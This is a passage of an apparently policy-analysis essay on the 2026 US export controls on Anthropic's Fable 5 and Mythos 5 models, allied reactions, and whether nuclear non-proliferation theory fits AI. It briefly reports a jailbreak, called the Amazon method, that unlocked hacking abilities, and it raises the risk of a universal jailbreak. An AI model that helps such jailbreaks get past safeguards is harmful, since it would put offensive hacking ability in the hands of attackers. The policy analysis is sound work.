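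S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, defended the decision as based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI could have held that view and still judged the remaining risk too high, but the letter did not give that reasoning.

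The government's case also had support outside the Amazon report. Anthropic said Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and thought someone would probably find a "universal" jailbreak eventually. That would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities at once, whereas the Amazon method unlocked one narrow behaviour. Stopping access early is safer than waiting for such a discovery. But a rule based on nationality was a poor way to address this danger, since an American criminal could use the same prompts as a foreign one.

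Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a transparent process set by law. But it argued that if every developer had to withdraw a model over one narrow jailbreak, none could release new models, because no company could promise a model that resisted every jailbreak.

### Whether an answer is an export

The letter relied on two legal powers. A 2018 statute lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export regulation lets it require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent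 for using that fear to require licences for every foreign person.

The department had also never treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had not treated remote use as an export either. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it told companies that using cloud software without receiving the underlying technology was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought existing law did not already do so.

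Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the argument about users inside the United States, where releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. A Fable user sees only answers, never the weights or the code. The department could reply that answers are enough for distillation. The essay counters that engineers can sometimes reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the rules do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

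On this reasoning, the department's authority was strongest over foreign employees who worked directly with the weights and weakest over customers. The January 2025 chip rule, since abandoned, would have created an export category for weights.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. A week later the department lifted the requirement but still claimed it could impose one.

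### The G7 request and the end of the controls

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began a summit in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries discussed wider access with Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). Their idea was to exempt "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, also raised it with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

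Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, reportedly asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. An American official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical" because the restrictions were meant to protect American technology, according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reported that the talks were exploratory and produced no agreement.

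On 26 June, the administration made exceptions to the ban in a second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners and their foreign employees. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that these partners were more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. A British engineer at an approved American bank could therefore use Mythos 5, while a British bank could not. The ban two weeks earlier had been based on nationality alone, but the exemption depended on a person's employer.

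OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6, on the same day. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the administration had requested the limit rather than requiring a licence, and that OpenAI offered a preview only to government-approved partners. After what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to take the request seriously.

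On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, at the cost of blocking more harmless programming requests. The company also promised to:

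- give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards;
- report significant jailbreaks and misuse quickly;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- work towards a common voluntary standard for developers.

Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

Allied governments may have helped end the controls, but the timing suggests that Anthropic's concessions mattered more. Washington refused the G7 request in mid-June, and it first relaxed the controls only for American organisations. On 30 June, foreign Glasswing partners were still waiting for Mythos 5. Anthropic was discussing their access with officials, even though the law no longer required a licence.

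### How excluded allies responded

The European Union kept asking for access to Mythos so it could study the model's effects on cybersecurity. In early July, Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the Commission hoped to step up talks with Anthropic. He added that European legislation was not up for negotiation. In the meantime, the EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The United Arab Emirates asked for a part in the process. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, wanted trusted partners to apply similar standards together "rather than having something that gets imposed".

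Others concluded that they should depend less on American companies. Semafor reported that the EU spoke of a need for "technological sovereignty" and that Canada's leader warned about relying on a few powerful American firms. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 governments were annoyed that non-American users were treated differently.

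Building a European alternative would be expensive. France's leading AI company, Mistral, was seeking funds at a valuation of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) quotes the analyst Leicht, who thought no other country was close enough in data centres or chip production to make the administration hesitate. Chinese open-weight models were another option, though a government worried about relying on the United States might not want to rely on Chinese developers instead.

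The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June despite the ban, when Europeans still had no access to either model. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments' approach is to work with American suppliers where possible, adding, "We'll build around what we can't." A government can join an American supply-chain initiative and also pay for a domestic model, so neither choice alone shows whether it has accepted American leadership.

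American critics worried that the controls would hurt their own country's exports. Kerry (2026) pointed out that the administration was promoting American AI abroad while cutting foreigners off from the best American models. The research firm Gartner said this was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and warned customers to plan for it to happen again. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that Anthropic's and OpenAI's valuations depended on worldwide adoption. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that such volatile controls also weakened international work on AI safety.

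These warnings describe a plausible long-term effect. The controls lasted less than three weeks, too short for most buyers to change supplier, and the responses recorded in June were mainly statements and requests. Purchases over the following years would better show whether buyers had lost trust.

### Who chooses the trusted partners

In July the government extended its influence over who received new models. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration now dictated which organisations got the latest ones, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made through Glasswing and a similar programme, Daybreak (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases. Both accounts may be true, because the report concerned early access for chosen partners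 and the denial concerned releases.

Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, connects the change to a government programme called Gold Eagle. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary, but the Commerce Department had shown in June that it could act against a company whose model worried it.

Officials said they had finished the review framework by 1 August, the deadline set by the June order, but would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Some large companies had seen the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that a coalition from the left and right wanted the government to publish them, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

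There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published test for hacking ability could reveal to attackers which skills the government fears most, or let developers train their models to pass it. Those reasons apply much less to the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies competing to join a programme that outsiders did not understand. A foreign hospital or power company that failed to get in could not tell whether it was kept out by its security, its nationality or its government's relations with Washington.

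Lawmakers also criticised an "ad-hoc" strategy, Tucker reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had noted in July that the voluntary design would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if the definition of a covered model was too narrow.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public at the start of September but kept Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

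### Britain's testing institute

Britain set up its AI Security Institute after hosting the first international AI safety summit in 2023. The institute tests leading models for dangerous abilities and possible misuse, often before their release. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch, so the British government had already examined the model when it failed to win an exemption at the G7.

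On 25 September Reuters reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute for the time being. Officials wanted to make American systems secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes "Because they're American companies" as a reason for putting the American review first.

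The security argument has some merit for models that find software flaws, because whoever tests such a model first may learn of weaknesses in American systems before their owners can repair them. But a closely allied government's testers are an unlikely source of attacks, and delaying their tests means fewer people look for faults in the safeguards before the public gets the model. The request also did not stop ordinary use, so a British company could subscribe to Fable 5.1 while the British government waited to test its successor.

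It is unclear how much of the change the US government prompted. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. The White House request may explain both refusals, or Anthropic may have had its own reasons for the first.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. Developers could again give Britain early access without angering the White House, according to the Reuters account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. Two days before the Telegraph's report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the reversal may have been part of a broader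 move towards safety rules. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) described the reversal as a big win for Britain, which was preparing to call for international regulation.

The review framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026) called the arrangements a "de facto" licensing system. Conner's open questions included which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it did, Britain's renewed access was an exception that Washington could withdraw before any later release.

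## How far the nuclear reasoning applies to AI

The White House took only weeks to reverse its request to keep new models from British testers. A state that sells an enrichment plant cannot reverse the sale so easily, because the buyer's engineers still know how to run the plant. That difference is a reason to check each nuclear theory against the AI record before relying on it. The evidence on AI is also thinner. Historians can read the secret papers in which Eisenhower's officials discussed Soviet propaganda, but most American and Chinese government papers on AI remain closed, so researchers must rely on public statements and the order of events.

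### Competitive shaming

If Chinese criticism affects Washington as Soviet criticism may have done in 1953, we would expect American officials to worry about how other countries receive it and then change a policy to address it. China has offered plenty of criticism, from Premier Li Qiang's warning about an "exclusive game" in July 2025 to the foreign ministry's attack on the San Francisco Declaration.

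The withdrawal of the three-group chip ranking in May 2025 is the best candidate for a response to China. The Commerce Department complained that the ranking had downgraded dozens of countries, so it did care what they thought. But those governments and the chip makers had their own reasons to object, and didn't need China to point them out.

The timing does not support the shaming explanation either. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence institute, presents Li's speech as Beijing's response to a change the United States had already made. In February 2025 Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and the ranking was gone three months later.

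American criticism of China has had no more visible effect. When American officials complained about distillation, Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique and did not offer to restrain the companies.

### Outbidding

A contest of offers should produce a different pattern, in which terms improve after a rival makes an offer, and improve most for countries that could choose either side. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended something close to this when the ranking was about to disappear. It proposed keeping a system of country groups but giving India, Israel and Poland better treatment and using chips as leverage.

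The Gulf agreements fit the pattern best, because Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had ties to both the United States and China, and David Sacks defended giving them better terms as a way to keep them from turning to China. However, Huawei had few chips to spare in 2025, so the United States was improving its terms before China could make a competing offer. This still counts as outbidding if US officials expected a Chinese offer later, but that is harder to prove than a response to an actual offer.

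Money explains much of the same behaviour. The Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States, and Nvidia wanted the sales. The strongest evidence for a commercial motive is that Washington also agreed to sell chips to China and take a share of the revenue. A government that only wanted to keep other countries away from Chinese AI would hardly help China build more of it. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that the administration accepted more commercial cooperation between American and Chinese AI companies even while talking about winning a race. Howard Lutnick offered a strategic reason, which was his hope of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. But Colgan and Miller's theory does not cover plans to make the rival itself dependent.

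China's free models are a more substantial offer than its chips. The House committee chairs called for American open models in response to a Chinese offer, which is the order the theory requires. But their call is so far only a recommendation, and the customers they were worried about were American companies.

### Limits agreed by both rivals

Inter-hierarchy cooperation in AI would mean that the United States and China agreed not to share certain technology with anyone else. For example, they might bar companies from publishing the weights of models above a set level of capability.

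In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, calls a valuable first step. That commitment applies to the two countries' own forces. The summit between Trump and Xi in May 2026 led to plans for government talks on AI safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced the talks as a formal outcome while Washington issued no matching statement. The Center for American Progress, a Democratic-leaning policy institute, wanted the two presidents to issue a joint statement after a meeting in September. None of these steps limits what either country supplies to others, and a shared fear of accidents is enough to explain them.

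The conditions that made such a deal attractive in the 1960s are also missing. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the superpowers held back because a friendly state with nuclear weapons became harder to lead. China loses little influence when a company in Brazil downloads a Chinese model, and it may gain some. If China stopped its own companies from publishing models, they would lose users. Even a very patient government has no reason to accept the deal if it would lose more through restraint than the influence it would protect. That could change if models became so dangerous that China feared what any user might do with them.

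Some scholars see a stronger case for agreement on building AI than on sharing it. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. According to an article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, a close race makes a truce more sensible because both sides could then reach powerful AI at about the same time and keep the existing balance of power.

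Whether restraint is rational depends on how dangerous racing is, as a simple game between two states, with invented numbers, shows. A state scores 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, −3 if it holds back while the other races, and 0 if both race. Each state that races also adds some chance of a disaster that would lower each state's score by 20.

- If the added chance is below 5 percent, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does.
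- If it is between 5 and 15 percent, each does better by holding back, but only if the other holds back too.
- If it is above 15 percent, each does better by holding back in any case.

Verification matters most in the middle range, where both sides want the same outcome but neither dares to act first. Governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about which game they are playing.

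The numbers are based on two equal rivals. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) thinks the inequality between the United States and China is the main obstacle to a deal, because China will not accept one that leaves it permanently second. Salib therefore wants the United States to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

### Who could form a cartel

Gheorghe's supplier cartel works when the main sellers all refuse to sell the same things. A chip cartel is possible because few countries can make chips or the machines that print them. Japan and the Netherlands matched American limits on chipmaking equipment in 2023, at a cost to their companies. Pax Silica has since brought many of the suppliers together.

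But Pax Silica has no common list of things its members refuse to sell, and some members joined mainly as customers. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) celebrates Israel and Qatar acceding to the same American-led framework within 48 hours. That shows how attractive American technology is, but not that suppliers can act together. Washington also needs a cartel less than it did in 1975, because its export law already reaches foreign products made with American technology. Washington has used that power to loosen limits as well as tighten them, most obviously by licensing H200 sales to China.

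A cartel for AI models would differ from a nuclear one because it would need every capable developer, including the Chinese ones, to join before the first release. If nine of ten nuclear suppliers refuse to sell, a buyer has to find the tenth, negotiate a price and wait years for a plant, and the other nine governments can put pressure on both sides in the meantime. A sale also reaches only its buyer, as when France undercut the Americans in 1978 and supplied hot cells to Romania alone. But if nine of ten AI companies agree not to publish a model with a certain ability and the tenth publishes its weights, everyone has the model within hours.

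Withholding chips would still limit how many copies of a large model a country could run, but it would do much less to stop someone who needed only one copy for a short time.

AI models have spread widely, which fits Gheorghe's prediction that controls will be weak when great powers compete intensely. But the models cost almost nothing to copy, so they would probably have spread even if the United States and China were on friendly terms.

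The record gives each explanation a different amount of support:

| Explanation | What should happen | Record, 2022–2026 | Other possible cause | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive shaming | Criticism leads a rival to change policy | Frequent criticism, no change clearly traced to it | Complaints from allies and companies | Weak |
| Outbidding | Terms improve to beat a rival's offer | Better American terms for the Gulf; free Chinese models | Sales and investment | Moderate |
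| Inter-hierarchy cooperation | Joint limits on what others receive | Talks on safety and human control of nuclear weapons | Shared fear of accidents | None yet |
| Supplier cartel, chips | Suppliers refuse the same sales | Dutch and Japanese equipment limits; American sales to China | Reach of American law | Partial |
| Supplier cartel, models | All capable developers withhold weights | Chinese companies publish them | Low cost of copying | None |

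### What a supplier can take back

In *Sharing Vulcan's Secrets*, an MIT doctoral thesis, Sand (2021) asks why advanced states give others the ability to produce weapons. The study uses more than 40,000 pages of archival documents on British and American decisions, during and between the World Wars, about what to share with each other, Japan and the Soviet Union.

Sand starts from the premise that a state can leave an alliance or stop selling arms, but cannot take back an ability it has passed on. The consequences last as long as the technology stays relevant. Sand therefore expects leaders to share only under a severe threat, either to their state or to the organisation they run. How freely they share then depends on how likely a future enemy is to obtain the technology, through a leak or because the recipient turns hostile, and on how quickly it will become obsolete.

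An example with invented numbers shows why obsolescence matters. A state faces a threat this year, and sharing a technology would be worth 10 points against it. In each later year there is a 10 percent chance that someone hostile has the technology, in which case the state would lose 20 points, so the expected loss is 2 points a year. Sharing is worthwhile if the technology becomes obsolete in less than five years. If it stays useful for 30 years, as an enrichment plant might, the expected loss is 60 points. If the yearly chance rises to 60 percent, the expected loss is 12 points a year, which exceeds the 10-point benefit after a single year.

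AI suppliers can choose among forms of sharing that carry very different risks. Publishing a model's weights makes them available to friends and enemies at the same time, so an enemy will almost certainly obtain them. The supplier can never recall the weights, which makes publishing them the closest match to the sharing Sand describes.

A state with hosted access to an AI model depends on the supplier every time it uses the model, like an arms buyer who needs the seller for every shot. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recalls that two leading American models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government. No fuel supplier could have stopped a foreign reactor that quickly, since the fuel already in it would have kept it running for months. But the cut-off also hit American users, and harm to its own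 customers gives a supplier reason not to use such a threat often. Rasser wants Washington to have options between inaction and a complete shutdown.

If a supplier withdraws hosted access to an AI model, the customer still knows about any software flaws it has found. A company that has used the answers to train its own model, a process called distillation, also keeps that model. Suppliers have less control over chips than over hosted access, because a delivered chip keeps working without the seller's consent. They have more control over chips than over a distilled model, because a chip's owner will want a better one within a few years.

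Under Sand's theory, suppliers should share AI more readily than nuclear technology because AI becomes outdated faster. A centrifuge design from the 1970s can still produce bomb material, but Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos Preview within a year. Sharing the model with foreign power companies therefore gave away an advantage that would soon have disappeared anyway.

The comparison is less reassuring when the worry is harm rather than lost advantage. Defenders repair software flaws, so an old hacking model gradually has fewer to exploit. But a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus would stay just as capable after a better one appeared, and the virus would be no easier to treat. A supplier who relied on ageing alone to reduce the danger could therefore badly underestimate the biological risk.

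The supplier also regains influence as its models age. A country that has last year's weights will probably want this year's model, so it becomes dependent again every few months. Nuclear suppliers got a similar hold over customers from fuel and spare parts, but over decades. Sand's point about permanence therefore applies fully to the ability a country already has, but much less to its position in the race.

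### Companies, and the line between civil and military use

When Eisenhower offered to share nuclear technology, the American government owned nearly all of it. Private companies own the leading AI models and have their own reasons for deciding who gets them. The countries listed for Project Glasswing were all friendly to the United States, as a theory of hierarchy predicts, but Anthropic chose the partners itself. A list of recipients alone therefore cannot show whether it reflects government or company policy. The same problem arises with Chinese models, because DeepSeek and Alibaba could publish them to attract developers without any instruction from Beijing.

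*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, discusses the June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI, which show that this difference has limits. A determined government can control a hosted model owned by a company in its territory. If the government doesn't intervene, the company decides, so researchers should look for evidence of intervention before treating a company's choice as foreign policy.

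Civil and military uses are harder to separate in AI than in nuclear energy, although the nuclear boundary was never entirely clear. Inspectors can measure what an enrichment plant is making, and most reactor customers don't need one. Suppliers could therefore sell reactors but refuse to supply enrichment technology, and almost every bargain from Atoms for Peace to the Saudi agreement rests on that division.

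Little of the nuclear reasoning carries over to AI, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show. They are the same model with different safeguards. This is like selling every customer an enrichment plant and relying on a lock to stop it from enriching uranium above 5 percent. Such a lock can be useful as long as the supplier runs the plant, but a user who has the weights of an open model can retrain it to remove the safeguards.

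The Technology Policy Institute's *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* concludes that AI's rapid growth in capability, its many uses and its "nearly free proliferation" do not fit templates designed for other dangerous technologies. That seems right for published models, but it is too sweeping for chips and hosted models, because a supplier can still refuse a shipment or close an account.

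### Sharing safety methods with a rival

States sometimes want their rivals to have better safety technology. Americans, for example, were safer if a Soviet officer could not fire a missile without permission. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) studies why sharing such technology sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, even when both sides want to prevent accidents. Much of the paper concerns permissive action links, electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code.

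Ding compares four American efforts to share technology for securing nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Russia in the 1990s, China in the 1990s and Pakistan in the 2000s. Early locks on nuclear weapons were simple enough that much of the help consisted of sharing the idea. Later systems were built deep into the weapon, and a written description left out much of what engineers needed to know. Passing on that knowledge took repeated contact between specialists who trusted each other. American and Russian weapons scientists developed such contact in the 1990s. The Americans had much weaker ties with their Chinese and Pakistani counterparts, and efforts to share the more complex technology with them failed.

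Four cases cannot fully separate technical trust from politics. Scientific contact between American and Chinese weapons laboratories broke down amid accusations of espionage that would have made almost any sensitive help difficult. Ding's argument is still useful because it explains why a political decision to help may not be enough.

The same division probably applies to AI safety. A developer can publish a list of dangerous abilities to test for, and a rival can use it without further help. A system that monitors a model while it runs is more like the later locks, since engineers have to fit it to a particular model and may need to know how that model was built. Helping a rival fit one could then reveal valuable secrets or make the rival's model more capable. The recipient also has reasons to be suspicious. China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about hidden controls in a chip, and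 it would presumably examine American software meant to supervise a Chinese model even more closely.

Most proposals for US–China contact start with simple kinds of sharing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests limited sharing of emerging threats and of the best ways to detect and reduce dangerous abilities, using government talks for some of this and unofficial meetings for less sensitive matters. Some of the necessary relationships already exist. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* counts twelve rounds of a dialogue on AI that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University began in October 2019. It argues that this work survived changes of government because, unlike climate cooperation, it never depended on a president's sponsorship. However, the organisers are a think tank and a university security centre, and Ding's cases suggest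 that sharing complex methods would need lasting contact between the engineers who build the systems.

### Proposals modelled on nuclear institutions

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) uses Eisenhower's 1953 speech as a model for AI policy in the United States and its democratic allies. These countries would regulate dangerous AI at home, share the benefits with countries that accepted similar rules, and use their control of the chip supply to keep others from undercutting them. O'Keefe told Lawfare that the plan mostly combines ideas others had already discussed.

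O'Keefe's plan avoids one weakness of Atoms for Peace, because suppliers keep leverage over customers who are waiting for the next generation of chips. But it shares another weakness, which is that exports come before agreed safety rules. Atoms for Peace supplied reactors and published sensitive research years before the IAEA had a working system of safeguards, and this helped India obtain its plutonium. American chip deals since 2025 have come with conditions on security and on keeping Chinese buyers out, but governments have not agreed on safety rules that customers would have to follow. The plan also assumes that the democratic suppliers want the same thing, yet in June 2026 the G7 governments could not agree on who should be allowed to use an American model.

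Other researchers want a stricter agreement led by the United States and China. Governments would cap the amount of computing used to train a model and track chips to check that nobody exceeded the cap, while existing AI services continued. A computing limit is the nearest equivalent to the IAEA's significant quantity, but it would become outdated much faster. Eight kilograms of plutonium is about as dangerous now as in 1970. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a sixth each year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 3 × 10^24 within two years to catch the same models. Inspectors would also have to watch 36 times as many possible users of a given amount of computing, or accept missing some.

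An "IAEA for AI" could mean anything from a standards body to a force of inspectors. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, makes the idea more concrete by assessing whether each of 24 tools used by the agency's safeguards department could apply to AI. The basic difficulty is that material accounting relies on uranium and plutonium not multiplying by themselves. Inspectors can notice that 8 kilograms are missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so there is no loss for them to find.

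In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Brundage thinks an AI agency modelled on the IAEA may eventually be necessary but would not be enough. Most people agree that AI should not escape control or make biological weapons easy to build, so governments could benefit from common basic rules. They agree much less about who should lead. IAEA inspections in Iran did not settle the conflict over the country's nuclear programme.

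Some critics reject AI arms control altogether. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) opposes limits on a technology that could greatly increase a state's power. The National Institute for Public Policy also published the objection that AI is a general-purpose capability, so counting and capping it like a class of weapons is a "category error". It adds that China is behind in models and hardware and would gain by slowing everyone else down.

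The first objection is strong against a treaty that tries to count models. It is weaker against controls on chips, because the institute itself describes the contest as competition over industrial inputs, which inspectors can count. The claim about Chinese motives seems to conflict with Salib's warning that China would refuse to be kept in second place. They could both be true of different treaties, since China could want a deal that let it catch up but reject one that preserved the American lead.

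Verification specialists tend to be less absolute. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) advises governments to avoid designing for the worst case, take definitions seriously and prepare the technical work before the politics are ready. It proposes starting that work with an exchange between verification experts. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western authors including Ding, is more cautious. It discusses three complementary methods, based on oversight, technical proof and infrastructure, and says that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

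The nuclear institutions that might serve as models for AI are themselves in poor condition. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that year ended without an agreed document. The report casts doubt on whether the treaties of the superpower era can be rebuilt in a world of three nuclear "peers", but suggests there may be more room for agreement where AI and nuclear weapons meet than on either subject alone.

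The test-ban talks of 1963 offer a more modest precedent. Governments could not agree on intrusive inspections, so they banned the tests they could detect from a distance and left out underground ones. An article in War on the Rocks applies the episode to AI. Data centres and their power supplies are visible, and an agreement could require their owners to hand over records of how they used the computers. Special hardware might also prove how a chip had been used without revealing the training method. A first such agreement would probably cover very large training runs, but would miss someone running a downloaded model on a few machines.
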